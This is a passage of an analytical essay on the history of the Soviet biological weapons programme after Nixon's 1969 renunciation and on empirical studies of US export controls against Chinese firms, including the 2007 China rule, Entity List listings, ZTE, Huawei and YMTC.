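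The interviewees largely agreed that the most influential advocate was Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and loyal Communist who became a full member of the Soviet Academy of Sciences in 1970. Soviet biology had fallen behind. Stalin and Khrushchev had both supported the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and biologists could not openly teach it until 1964. Even in the early 1970s, most Soviet microbiologists did not understand molecular biology. Ovchinnikov wanted money to catch up, and Zilinskas thinks he saw the military as the quickest way to get it. According to one story, which Zilinskas allows may be apocryphal, Ovchinnikov said the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support".

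In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly sent the Central Committee a memorandum calling for biological weapons based on the new techniques and for a long-term state commitment comparable to the nuclear programme. This account comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected to Britain in 1989. He had never read the memorandum and knew of it only from friends in the Academy, so his account is better evidence that Ovchinnikov lobbied for the programme than of the exact arguments he used.

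Soviet biologists had reasons unrelated to Nixon to worry about American science. Aleksandr Baev, a colleague of Ovchinnikov's, recalled noticing a paper in *Nature* on the isolation of a group of bacterial genes and a $10 million grant from Congress for genetics research. The paper appeared on 22 November 1969, three days before Nixon's announcement.

Ovchinnikov also needed support from the General Staff, because the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, left most decisions about weapons to the military. His main ally there was Colonel-General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who ran the existing programme. By the late 1960s the programme was achieving so little that, according to the Biopreparat scientist Igor Domaradskij, commanders considered closing it. Some officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary. Zilinskas suggests that Nixon's decision might have strengthened their case,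 since the Americans had also concluded that biological weapons had little military use. The announcement may therefore have pushed Moscow slightly towards restraint for a time.

The military balance, however, may have given the Soviet Union reasons to want biological weapons whether or not the United States had any. The General Staff believed the United States was ahead in missile quality, in missiles carrying several warheads and in the command of nuclear forces. After an all-out nuclear war, the Soviet Union would probably have been in worse condition than the United States, and an epidemic among the American survivors might have reduced the difference. Soviet planners also feared China's much larger population, and the two countries fought on their border in 1969. These ideas about wartime use come from scientists who had heard military colleagues talk, so they are only educated conjecture.

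KGB officers also told many scientists in the Soviet programme's secret laboratories that Nixon was lying, that American offensive research was continuing, and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. Smirnov probably made a similar argument to senior officers, claiming that the Americans had moved the work to universities and private companies. Some scientists found the KGB briefings crude, but most people in the programme had no other information.

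### The double agent

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American chemical and biological research. *Polyakov's Run* (Garthoff, 2000) describes the role of Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was secretly working for the United States. After November 1969 the messages sent through this channel included a claim that the United States still had a covert offensive biological weapons programme.

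Leitenberg says other parts of the government knew nothing about this until early 1971, when the National Security Council and the CIA found out. The messages stopped by mid-1971. It is unclear whether anyone sent Moscow a correction.

It is plausible that the false reports had some influence, since they continued through much of the period when Ovchinnikov was lobbying and ended only months before the approval that Leitenberg describes. Smirnov would have found them useful because his opponents could hardly have disproved them. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports that Leitenberg and Zilinskas, in their history, raised the possibility that false American stories had fuelled the Soviet effort.

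Two years later, however, Leitenberg told Congress he had concluded that the disinformation did not affect the Soviet decision. He based this on interviews with former Politburo staff, diplomats and senior weapons scientists, and also noted that Central Committee documents from 1986 to 1992 never mention the disinformation. The omission is weak evidence, because officials wrote those documents about 15 years after the decision. The interviews are more persuasive, though very few people had taken part in the decision and some of them were dead.

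There is also evidence that Soviet leaders already wanted to match the Americans before Nixon's announcement. Garthoff found a reference to a secret decree of 17 August 1967, in which they reviewed what they saw as a successful American chemical and biological programme and called for corresponding preparations. He could not obtain the decree. Some of the information behind it may have come from the earlier American deception, but the United States did have a large programme in 1967.

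The disinformation could explain why some officials distrusted Nixon. But Soviet military intelligence often exaggerated American strength without the FBI's help, and no available document connects the false reports to the decision to expand.

### Why the renunciation was hard to believe

The United States destroyed its biological weapons in 1971 and 1972, with American and foreign reporters watching, and began converting its laboratories to cancer research. In August 1972 it showed some of the laboratories to a Soviet delegation led by the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, who complained that the visit was superficial. By then the Soviet government had probably already approved an expansion of its own biological weapons program, so the visit came too late to prevent it.

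Closing the old laboratories could not disprove the theory that the work had moved elsewhere. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a Soviet analyst initially thinks Nixon's renunciation is 50 per cent likely to be genuine. The laboratories are certain to close if it is genuine, and 80 per cent likely to close as a cover if the Americans are cheating. Seeing them close would then raise the analyst's confidence only to about 56 per cent (1 ÷ (1 + 0.8)).

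A trusted agent then reports that secret work is continuing. If the analyst thinks such a report is ten times more likely when the Americans are cheating than when they are honest, the analyst's confidence in the renunciation falls to about 11 per cent. On these numbers, one false report lowers that confidence far more than all the closures raised it.

Inspections of sites chosen by the Soviets would have been better evidence, because a cheating government would find them riskier to allow. Even these might not have settled the matter, since offensive research can take place in an ordinary laboratory and the exception in Nixon's instructions would have allowed some experiments whose purpose inspectors could dispute.

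### Provocation or a failure to prevent?

The announcement may have provoked the Soviet expansion by creating an opportunity. Once the United States had given up its biological weapons, Moscow could have secretly built weapons that its rival neither had nor expected. Zilinskas thinks the prospect of such a surprise was an important part of the military argument.

But only a Soviet leader who believed Nixon could have seen this opportunity. Anyone who distrusted him would have thought the Americans were still competing. The Soviet government may have included people of both views. Zilinskas thinks the heads of the intelligence services probably knew that the American programme had ended but may not have told others. Even so, the case that the renunciation provoked Soviet expansion is weak, because no available document shows a Soviet leader arguing for expansion on the grounds that the Americans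 had stopped.

It is much clearer that the announcement failed to prevent the expansion of the Soviet programme. At best it removed one Soviet motive, fear of American biological weapons, and only for people who believed the announcement. Ovchinnikov still wanted money for biology, and the General Staff still worried about American missiles and the Chinese border. Moscow would probably have expanded its programme without the announcement.

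The announcement may still have briefly helped the Soviet officers who wanted to close the old programme. It also made a treaty easier to reach, and that treaty gave Moscow another reason to hide the new programme.

### The Biological Weapons Convention

Britain had proposed a treaty on biological weapons before Nixon's announcement. The United States had opposed a separate treaty in 1967 and 1968, so its later support was an important change. The renunciation deserves some credit for the agreement that followed, but many governments already doubted that biological weapons were militarily useful, which made both the renunciation and the treaty easier to accept.

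The Soviet Union opposed the British proposal until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, and was the first agreement since the Second World War to outlaw an entire class of weapons. It had no provision for inspections. According to Leitenberg, Britain's draft had included on-site verification and a ban on research, but American and Soviet negotiators took both out.

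Moscow therefore agreed to the ban at about the same time as it approved the expansion. Without inspections, it ran little risk of being caught. When it ratified the convention in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons.

### What did the United States lose?

The United States gave up weapons it had judged to be of little use and kept its nuclear deterrent and defensive research. Leitenberg found that Soviet biological weapons could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. They did threaten China, Europe and NATO forces in Europe. By 1990 the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents with their delivery systems, but its stockpiles still contained no genetically modified strains. An American biological arsenal would not have protected anyone from these diseases, and it probably would not have deterred an attack that nuclear weapons failed to deter.

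Continuing the American programme might have helped Soviet scientists. Almost every line of research they pursued after 1972 had a precedent in pre-1969 American work, and the Pentagon had carelessly published details of its biological bomblets.

The larger failure was in intelligence. Nixon had said that the renunciation would not leave the United States vulnerable to surprise, because its intelligence agencies would watch other countries' programmes. American officials became suspicious after anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and spread over part of the city. But they did not learn the scale of the Soviet effort until Pasechnik defected ten years later.

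## The 2007 China rule and the evidence on innovation under export controls

Economists can study American export controls in detail because Chinese customs data, company accounts and patent filings cover thousands of firms year by year. A 2007 US rule on goods with both civilian and military uses gave them an unusually good test, because BIS published a list of goods it might control and then dropped some of them. The firms that imported the dropped goods give a rough idea of what would have happened without the rule.

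### The draft and the final rule

BIS published its draft on 6 July 2006. It would have required American exporters to get a licence to sell China certain goods that had not previously needed one, if they knew, or should have known, that the buyer would put them to military use. The draft covered 77 customs categories of goods. After public comments closed in December, officials from several agencies reviewed the list. They considered how useful each item was to a military, how much of it American firms exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 categories and kept 59, including aircraft engines, machine tools, lasers and telecommunications equipment. BIS issued the final rule on 19 June 2007, more than eleven months after the draft.

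Civilian sales remained legal, but American exporters, especially small ones, struggled to work out which Chinese companies had military ties, and many avoided doubtful sales because they feared fines. BIS let Chinese firms apply to become "validated end-users", which could buy the goods without individual licences, but most could not meet the requirements.

### Two groups of importers

*Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two groups of Chinese firms, about 10,400 in total. Firms in the first group had imported at least one of the 59 controlled products before 2007, while those in the second had imported dropped products but no controlled ones. The researchers measured how much more the first group changed after 2007 than the second. In an invented example, the share of firms doing research rises from 30 to 40 per cent in the first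 group and from 30 to 36 per cent in the second. The researchers would attribute 4 percentage points of the first group's rise to the rule and treat the other 6 as growth that would have happened anyway.

The data run to 2013. After 2007, the value of controlled goods that the first group bought from the United States fell by 89.5 per cent relative to the second. Its purchases of those goods from all foreign countries fell by 55.4 per cent, so other foreign suppliers made up only part of the loss. Research and development (R&D) spending rose by 49.1 per cent and patent applications by 41.3 per cent. The changes were more modest in absolute terms, with the share of firms with any R&D spending rising by 3.6 percentage points, from 32 per cent, and the share applying for any patent rising by 2.8 points, from 12 per cent.

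Private firms accounted for most of the increase. Patents related to the controlled goods rose by 65.1 per cent and other patents by 41.6 per cent, so firms did more than copy the products they had lost access to. The number of patents that the Chinese authorities later granted also rose, which makes it less likely that firms were simply filing weak applications.

This estimate probably overstates the fall in imports. The first group consists of firms that had bought controlled goods before 2007. Many of these goods are machines that a factory buys once in several years, so some of the firms would have stopped buying them after 2006 even without the rule. The second group had no such purchases that could fall. When Liu and colleagues compared products instead of firms, the chance that a firm imported a given controlled product from the United States fell by only 5 percentage points, and the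 estimate was too imprecise to rule out no change.

The innovation results are also open to some doubt because the controlled and dropped goods belonged to different industries. Electrical machinery, which includes telecommunications equipment, was one of the two largest categories of controlled goods but not of dropped goods. *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) cites earlier research which found that Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment and computers outperformed other industries during a patenting boom between 2007 and 2011. If many importers of controlled goods were in those industries, their patenting would have grown faster even without the controls.

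Liu and colleagues addressed this problem in two ways. First, they paired each importer of controlled goods with a firm of similar size, industry and research history. Patents still rose, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant, so it could easily have been chance. They then compared the importers with a weighted mix of other firms, using only firms with complete records. This time R&D spending rose, but the increase in total patents was no longer significant. Patents related to the controlled goods rose under all three methods, which makes this the best-supported finding, and it is also the most relevant to substitution.

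### Did firms act between the draft and the final rule?

Before 2007, imports of controlled goods rose slightly in the first group relative to the second. Liu and colleagues suggest that this "could be due to anticipation", but the evidence is weak. They found no such rise when they compared products instead of firms, and neither R&D nor patenting increased before the rule.

Yearly data cannot separate the effect of the announcement from that of the rule. The researchers counted all of 2006 as before the rule, although the draft came out halfway through that year. If firms stockpiled that autumn, their later drop in imports would look larger than it was, and if they also started new research then, the later rise in R&D would look smaller. The final rule came out in mid-2007, so purchases that firms rushed through that spring count as made after the rule.

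Monthly data would help, but the comparison would still measure only differences between the two groups and cancel out any response they shared. Until June 2007 the draft threatened both groups, so importers of the 18 products that BIS later dropped had just as much reason to stock up or look for replacements. The 49.1 and 41.3 per cent increases therefore mostly reflect what happened after BIS had settled the list. The response to the draft may have been large or close to zero. To find out, researchers would need to compare both groups, month by month, with importers of goods that never appeared in the draft.

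### Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods

Like the importers, Chinese manufacturers of similar goods had a reason to innovate, because they might gain customers when an American supplier stopped selling. Liu and colleagues compared 1,321 Chinese suppliers of controlled goods with 677 suppliers of dropped goods. The first group's applications for patents related to the controlled goods rose by 361 per cent, while its R&D spending and other patenting barely changed.

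The percentage is so large because these firms had hardly patented in those fields before. Their applications rose from roughly two a year per hundred suppliers to nine. Even so, the shift towards the restricted technologies was real, and it lasted from 2007 until the data end in 2013.

The researchers had to identify suppliers from tax invoices from 2014, the first year available. Firms that tried to make the controlled goods but failed by then are missing, and some of the successful ones may have won these customers only after 2007. Both problems would make domestic suppliers look more successful than they were. Even so, the result suggests that much of the substitution investment may come from firms that the control did not directly affect.

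### Conflicting results from the Entity List

The 2007 rule restricted particular goods, whereas the Entity List restricts sales to particular organisations. Studies of innovation at Chinese firms on the list have found different results. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment*, found that R&D intensity, or research spending relative to a firm's size, rose by 16.58 per cent in the year after the United States listed a firm. Hayakawa and Yang found no significant rise in research spending or R&D intensity.

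In the World Bank paper *Technological Decoupling?*, Cao, de Nicola and colleagues (2024) found that patent applications fell by 9.9 per cent, or by 14 per cent when weighted by citations. In *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms*, Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa (2026) found that firms' revenue fell by 58 per cent, total assets by 36 per cent and employment by 33 per cent in their sample.

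All four studies compare changes in listed firms with changes in firms that were not on the list, but their samples and methods differ.

| Study | Firms | Years | How it chose comparison firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Manufacturers on Chinese stock exchanges | 2013–2022 | Unlisted firms, without correcting for how Washington selects its targets |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Manufacturers and IT firms on Chinese stock exchanges | 2015–2022 | The most similar unlisted firm for each listed one |
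| Cao and colleagues | 182 listed firms in a global patent database; main results cover those listed in 2013–2019 | 2006–2021 | Firms in the same sector with similar patent histories |
| Albertson and colleagues | 149 listed firms, both private and publicly traded | 2012–2024 | Similar firms that were not on the list at the time |

#### Research spending and firm size

Part of the disagreement over R&D may arise because R&D intensity rises when a firm shrinks and its research budget stays the same. Hayakawa and Yang found that total assets fell by about 6 per cent when a firm joined the list, while R&D spending did not change significantly. This would raise R&D as a share of assets by about 6 per cent (1 ÷ 0.94), well short of the 16.58 per cent that Hu and colleagues found.

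Some of the increase therefore needs another explanation. Hayakawa and Yang acknowledge that one of the tests by Hu and colleagues found higher R&D spending as well as higher R&D intensity. They object that listed firms were already more productive than others and received larger subsidies, so their research might have grown faster even without the listing. That is a good reason to prefer the matched comparison. But the matched comparison covers only the year of listing and the year after, which may be too short a time for a firm to hire engineers and start new projects.

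#### What a firm loses

An importer under the 2007 rule lost some of its inputs but could otherwise operate as before. Its sales fell by only 3.4 per cent relative to the comparison group, so it could still afford more research. A firm on the Entity List usually needs a licence for everything subject to US export rules, and most applications face a presumption of denial. If its revenue falls by more than half, as Albertson and colleagues estimate, it will find it much harder to pay for research, even if it badly needs substitutes.

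Albertson and colleagues' estimates are much larger than the 6 per cent fall in assets that Hayakawa and Yang found. One likely reason is that Hayakawa and Yang counted every publicly traded company in a listed firm's corporate group as sanctioned, including some that may have lost little. Albertson and colleagues also followed firms for longer and found that the damage grew over five years. The firms they studied were fairly small, averaging about 640 employees before listing.

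Their results cover only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese organisations on the list, because they lacked enough data on the rest. They also required at least three years of accounts after listing, which excluded firms that collapsed quickly, so it is unsurprising that the survivors' solvency was largely unchanged. Finally, they assumed that firms did not prepare for their listing. Any stockpiling before listing would make the later fall in assets look too large.

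The World Bank results suggest that losing collaborators also affects innovation. Cao and colleagues found that the drop in patenting came entirely from firms that had previously worked with American inventors, while other firms may have patented more. The drop was also smaller among firms that already held many patents. The 2007 rule mostly limited importers' access to goods, which may be easier to replace than experienced collaborators.

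Patents also rose modestly in the technology fields whose inventions the sanctioned fields use, similar to what happened among Chinese suppliers after 2007. Patenting fell in fields that build on the sanctioned ones.

#### Subsidies and stockpiles

Chinese government subsidies to listed firms rose by about 23 per cent in the year of listing, according to Hayakawa and Yang. The increase was significant for firms facing a presumption of denial, but not for those whose applications BIS reviewed case by case. Firms under case-by-case review built up their inventories instead. Hayakawa and Yang think these firms were probably preparing for stricter rules. If so, this was pull-forward buying by firms that could still obtain some of what they needed.

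Hu and colleagues also attribute the rise in R&D intensity partly to subsidies and inventories, and partly to greater risk-taking. The effect was stronger in state-owned firms, whereas private firms had led the response to the 2007 rule. A subsidy can keep a laboratory open after its firm has lost customers, but some of that money might otherwise have supported research elsewhere in China.

Although research spending rose in this sample, Hu and colleagues found little or no improvement in innovation outputs, and in some cases a decline. Their results are therefore closer to the World Bank's than they first appear. A firm that loses foreign technology and research partners may have to spend more on research and still produce less innovation.

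#### What patents leave out

Patents are a poor measure of whether China can replace a particular American product. Chinese applicants filed fewer than 140,000 patents a year in the 1990s and nearly 1.6 million in 2022, so researchers are looking for a small effect within much larger growth. A patent is also little evidence that a factory can make the product reliably and at a reasonable price.

Listing may also change how much a firm patents without changing what it can do. A firm that loses its foreign customers has less reason to patent abroad, and Cao and colleagues found that international applications fell. It may also prefer to keep its methods secret. A firm that wants subsidies may instead file patents of little value to show that it is innovating. Counting citations only partly solves this problem, since a firm may be cited less just because foreign inventors no longer work with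 it.

None of these studies measured how long Chinese firms took to produce a working substitute, which largely determines how long a control constrains them. Patent counts don't show this, because a firm could double its patenting and still be ten years from a usable jet engine, or be about to start production without having filed any patents.

#### When unlisted firms respond too

These studies all rely on comparison firms that the restrictions did not affect. *Export Restrictions and the Ripple Effect* (Liu, Ruan and Zheng, 2025), a preliminary draft, casts doubt on that assumption. It found that patenting rose among listed firms, contrary to the World Bank result, and that research spending and patenting also rose among unlisted Chinese firms that imported the same restricted goods. The unlisted firms could still buy from the United States. They may have been competing for business that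 listed firms had lost, or they may have feared being listed next. The second explanation would be an announcement effect, since one firm's listing would have warned others.

If unlisted firms increase their research, comparing them with listed firms will make the effect of the controls look too small. Hayakawa and Yang accept that this could explain their result, since the wider trade conflict may have pushed both groups in the same direction. Their finding shows only that listed firms did not increase their spending noticeably more than similar unlisted firms, which is compatible with a large increase in Chinese research overall. This problem is probably worse after 2018, when many Chinese technology companies had reason to expect controls, than in 2007.

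### The cost to American suppliers

The same lists have also been expensive for American companies. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study, examined 156 American suppliers whose Chinese customers BIS had added to the Entity List or two related lists between 2010 and 2022. In the 20 days after the announcement, the suppliers' share prices fell by an average of 2.5 per cent more than market movements would predict. The average supplier lost $857 million in market value, and together the suppliers lost about $130 billion.

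These losses reflect what investors expected, and share prices may have recovered later. But over the following three years, the suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their employment by 6.6 per cent relative to similar American firms that also exported to China. Banks also charged the suppliers higher interest rates. Investment in buildings and equipment did not fall significantly, so the suppliers seem to have cut jobs before their longer-term plans.

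Many suppliers went further than the law required. They became more likely to drop Chinese customers that were not on any list, and they took on fewer new ones. Crosignani and colleagues suggest that the suppliers feared further controls or feared that these customers would resell the goods to a listed firm. American exporters had been similarly cautious after the 2007 rule. Such caution may help a control work by closing off indirect routes to the target. It also costs American firms sales that the government never meant to stop, and gives unlisted Chinese firms a reason to look for other suppliers.

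The suppliers did not find enough new customers at home or in allied countries to replace those they had lost in China. Listed Chinese firms adapted more easily, at least as measured by their total number of suppliers, which did not change significantly. They formed new relationships with Chinese suppliers, and firms outside the United States that already sold to them earned more revenue, especially those based in countries allied with Washington. But the fall in the listed firms' own revenue suggests that many of them did not get equally good products from their replacement suppliers.

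Listings usually took effect about five days after BIS announced them, and most of the fall in share prices came within the first few days. American shareholders therefore began losing money around the time of the announcement, before many Chinese firms had lost any supplies. Share prices had not fallen abnormally in the previous ten days, which suggests that investors did not anticipate individual listings. Chinese customers may have been better prepared. If they had stocked up beforehand, their American suppliers' sales would have risen temporarily, giving shareholders little reason to worry.

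Defenders of export controls do not dispute that American firms lose sales. CSIS's *Back & Forth 5*, a reply to Marco Macchiavelli, who co-wrote the New York Fed study, argues that the relative position of American and foreign firms matters more. On this view, an American firm losing Huawei's business is less serious than a foreign competitor taking that business and helping China reach the frontier. The comparison is fair, and some of the evidence favours the controls. Listed Chinese firms lost a much larger share of their revenue than American suppliers did, although the two estimates come from different samples.

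CSIS also says that effective controls must block sales from other countries. The controls in the New York Fed study often did not block them, since allied suppliers gained business. A listed firm's loss is also not necessarily a loss to China, because an unlisted Chinese competitor may take over its customers.

The effect on American innovation is less certain. Liu, Ruan and Zheng found that the value of American suppliers' patents declined after their customers were added to the list, but this finding also comes from their preliminary draft. The evidence that commercial losses spread beyond the restricted trade is firmer. *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, examines the 2014 US controls on exports to Russia. American firms that sold the restricted goods also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell. The share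 of American exports subject to controls doubled between 2010 and 2024, so more firms are now exposed to such losses.

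## ZTE, Huawei and preparation for controls not yet imposed, 2018 to 2020

When the United States restricts one Chinese company, others may conclude that they could be next. In April 2018 it barred American suppliers from selling to ZTE, China's second-largest maker of telecommunications equipment, and in May 2019 it restricted sales to Huawei, the largest. Chinese companies that could still buy freely began to stockpile American products and look for replacements.

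### The ban on ZTE

In March 2017 ZTE admitted breaking American sanctions on Iran and North Korea. It agreed to pay $1.19 billion and accepted a suspended seven-year ban on receiving American goods and technology. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), ZTE then lied about disciplining the employees responsible, who had received full bonuses. BIS activated the ban on 15 April 2018. According to Covington's *Department of Commerce Activates Denial Order Against Chinese Telecommunications Company ZTE* (2018), it took effect immediately and would have lasted until March 2025.

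American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of ZTE's components, according to a legal alert on JD Supra, and ZTE had to shut down operations. On 13 May President Trump tweeted that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, were "working together" to get the company back into business. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) sets out the terms of a settlement reached in June. ZTE paid another $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow, replaced its board and senior managers, and agreed to ten years of oversight by monitors the department chose. Under the settlement, the department lifted the ban in July, after 88 days.

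The Commerce Department said the ban had nothing to do with trade policy, which implied that Chinese companies had little to fear if they obeyed American export rules. Trump made this harder to believe when he reversed a legal penalty after dealing with Xi. Lifting the ban restored ZTE's supplies, but by then large Chinese electronics companies had seen how quickly Washington could stop one of them from operating.

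### The reaction in China

Five days after the ban began, Xi told a national conference that China had to develop "core technologies" itself, then toured chip and fibre-optic companies in Wuhan. In May Pony Ma, chairman of Tencent, said the ZTE case had shown that China's advanced mobile payments were of little use without phones, microchips and operating systems. Later that year the computer scientist Tan Tieniu told senior legislators that the ban "fully demonstrates" the importance of technology China could control, as DigiChina's *China’s Efforts to Build the Semiconductors at AI’s Core* (2018) reports.

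These speeches are weak evidence of a change in policy. Xi had spoken often about core technologies at a similar conference in 2016, according to DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Puts ‘Indigenous Innovation’ and ‘Core Technologies’ at the Center*, and a phrase Tan used for these technologies dated to at least 2006. Leaders who already wanted self-reliance had good reason to cite ZTE to support it.

The money is also hard to attribute to the ban. Caixin Global's *The Wake-Up Call for China's Chip Industry* (2018) reported in July that the national chip fund was raising 150 billion yuan ($22 billion), and that Alibaba and the appliance maker Gree had promised to invest billions of yuan in chips. But Firstpost's *China will consider accelerating its chip making technologies* had reported in April that the fund closed a round worth about $32 billion the month before the ban. The reports conflict on amount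 and timing. If the April report is right, the ban did not prompt the fundraising, though it may have affected how the fund spent the money. Two unnamed people told reporters that the fund would now favour domestic chip design over overseas deals.

### Huawei's controls and grace periods

Huawei started preparing before the United States restricted it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Huawei’s Chip Stockpiling Bring China’s 2018 Trade Surplus Down?* cites reports that Huawei stored between three months' and a year's worth of chips in the second half of 2018. The rise in China's chip imports is consistent with this, although higher chip prices explain part of it. Thurrott's *Huawei’s Plan for the U.S. Blacklisting?* says sources told the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the stockpiling began later, at the end of 2018, just after Canada arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou.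 Purchases before the arrest were more likely a response to ZTE's experience, while later ones may have been prompted by Huawei's own legal trouble.

The controls on Huawei then arrived in stages.

| Date | American action | What Huawei could still get without a new licence |
|---|---|---|
| 16 May 2019 | BIS adds Huawei and 68 affiliates to the Entity List | Most foreign-made chips, including Huawei's own designs |
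| 20 May 2019 | BIS issues a temporary licence, later extended five times to 13 August 2020 | American goods and services for existing networks and phones |
| 15 May 2020 | BIS extends the foreign direct product rule to chips made abroad to Huawei's designs with American equipment | Chips already in production, if shipped within 120 days, and other companies' ready-made foreign chips |
| 17 August 2020 | BIS widens the rule to foreign chips designed by others | Very few advanced chips |

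The temporary licence contributed little to the stockpile because it generally did not cover new chip purchases. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wanted to give telephone companies and other customers time to replace Huawei equipment (*Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List*, 2020). Each extension lasted about six weeks to three months, so those customers repeatedly faced deadlines that BIS then postponed.

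Huawei benefited much more from a gap in the Entity List. Its chip design subsidiary, HiSilicon, could keep ordering from Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. BIS took a year to close this gap. When it did, Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross complained that Huawei had stepped up "an indigenization effort" that still relied on American technology. The original listing had therefore encouraged some of the substitution that the new rule was meant to stop.

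The 120-day grace period covered only chips that a factory had begun making by 15 May 2020. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Addresses Huawei's Efforts to Undermine Entity List* says the grace period was meant to protect foreign chipmakers from sudden losses. *TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (Frumusanu, 2020) reports that TSMC took no new Huawei orders after 15 May. Huawei could therefore use the four months to collect chips it had already ordered, but not to order more from TSMC.

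China's Ministry of Commerce responded to the May rule by threatening to publish a list of "unreliable" foreign companies. It had announced the list a year earlier without publishing it.

### How many chips did Huawei buy?

News reports said Huawei spent 167.7 billion yuan ($23.45 billion) on stockpiling in 2019, 73 per cent more than in 2018. This appears to be a misreading, as the figure seems to be the value of everything Huawei had in stock at the end of the year. If so, its stocks grew by about 71 billion yuan, or $10 billion, over the year. Some of that growth would be expected, because Huawei's revenue grew by 19 per cent in 2019 and a growing company needs more parts. If stocks had grown at the same rate as revenue, they would have ended the year about $7 billion lower.

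By May 2020 Huawei had enough Intel server processors and Xilinx programmable chips to last one and a half to two years, according to Nikkei's sources, cited in CnTechPost's *Huawei has stockpiled US chips for 2 years' use including Intel CPU* (2020). A year earlier it had reportedly held only six to twelve months' supply of key parts.

Huawei prepared particularly well for its base-station business. TSMC began increasing production of Tiangang, the main chip in Huawei's 5G base stations, in late 2019, several months before any American rule covered it. TechCentral, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that TSMC shipped more than two million of the chips before the September 2020 cutoff. Huawei told Chinese telephone companies that it could supply them through 2021 and beyond. But it was short of some secondary parts, and replacing them with less sophisticated Chinese ones may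 have made the stations use more power. Huawei promised to pay part of the extra electricity bill.

Huawei's phone business had much less time. The company reportedly ordered 15 million Kirin chips for its new flagship phone and received about 8.8 million by the deadline, according to leaked figures in PhoneArena's *U.S. export rule change puts TSMC and Huawei in a bind*. Another estimate was 10 million, enough for about half a year. The phone went on sale only that autumn, so Huawei had little chance to stockpile its newest chip earlier. In March 2021 an analyst at Counterpoint Research expected Huawei's supply of phone chips to run out by the end of June.

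The stockpile was also expensive. *Huawei's plan to stockpile chips didn't pay off* (Barrett, 2021) reported that Huawei's cash flow fell by 61.5 per cent in 2020, to $5.4 billion. Growth in its consumer business dropped from 45.1 per cent to 3.3 per cent, and total revenue fell by 11 per cent in the last quarter. Barrett's verdict that the plan didn't pay off is fair for phones but too harsh for the company as a whole, because the base-station chips kept Huawei in the Chinese 5G market. Phone sales abroad had also suffered since 2019 from the loss of Google's apps, which stockpiling chips could not fix.

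Suppliers lost business too. China's share of TSMC's revenue fell from 22 to 6 per cent between early 2020 and early 2021. The evidence that losing Huawei's business slowed research is weaker. CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* found that American and allied chip companies affected by the 2019 listing raised R&D spending by about 30 per cent over two years, roughly as much as unaffected ones. The comparison covers at most 30 large companies in a growing industry, so it could easily miss harm to smaller suppliers.

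### YMTC prepares without being restricted

Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC) makes flash memory, the chips that store data in phones and computers. It opened in Wuhan in 2016 with heavy state backing. In late 2018 Washington cut off another new Chinese memory maker, Fujian Jinhua, from the American equipment it needed, after prosecutors accused it of stealing technology. Jinhua had been months away from full production. Its American suppliers left and work on its expansion stopped, as the South China Morning Post's *The chip maker caught in US assault on China’s tech ambitions* reported. YMTC depended on much the same kinds of equipment.

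In 2019 YMTC began a review of its suppliers that occupied more than 800 people full time for two years, including suppliers' staff, according to Nikkei Asia's May 2021 investigation, *US-China tech war*. Reviewers traced parts down to the screws and bearings in the machines and scored each supplier for geopolitical risk. YMTC sent engineers to local toolmakers' factories to check that the toolmakers had reported the origins of their parts truthfully. In 2020 it brought in hundreds of engineers, many from these toolmakers, to work three shifts a day in its plant, replacing as many foreign tools as they could. Managers raised the target for Chinese machines almost every month.

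No significant American control applied to YMTC at the time, so it kept building production lines with American machines while it developed a "Plan B". YMTC and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, together opened a warehouse for parts they feared losing access to.

Of the cases here, YMTC is the clearest example of a company investing in substitutes because it expected controls. Its suppliers were still serving it, so a shortage cannot explain why it spent so much on replacing them. A company that has already lost its supplier has to find another, so its spending shows little about what it would have done on a warning alone. Research spending by firms on the Entity List is also hard to interpret, because these firms often receive extra subsidies and lose revenue.

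Nikkei relied on unnamed sources, and YMTC denied the report, saying in a statement quoted by Pan in *China’s top memory chip maker YMTC denies report* that it did not want to exclude partners from "any specific region". But YMTC would have had good reason to deny such a programme even if it existed, since it still needed American suppliers and wanted to avoid Washington's attention. One of its vice presidents had said publicly in September 2020 that over 80 per cent of its equipment came from the United States and Japan and that Chinese suppliers could not yet replace all of it, which suggests YMTC had at least been looking into whether they could.

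YMTC may simply have been carrying out government policy. The national chip fund owned 24 per cent of it, and its executives flew to Beijing every month to report on progress in replacing American technology. But YMTC's risk scores were higher for American parts than for Japanese or European ones, which suggests that it also feared sanctions. A company that only wanted to buy Chinese would have treated all foreign parts alike. The government may well have ordered the review, but it too appears to have been worried about American controls.

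### Had China already decided to replace American technology?

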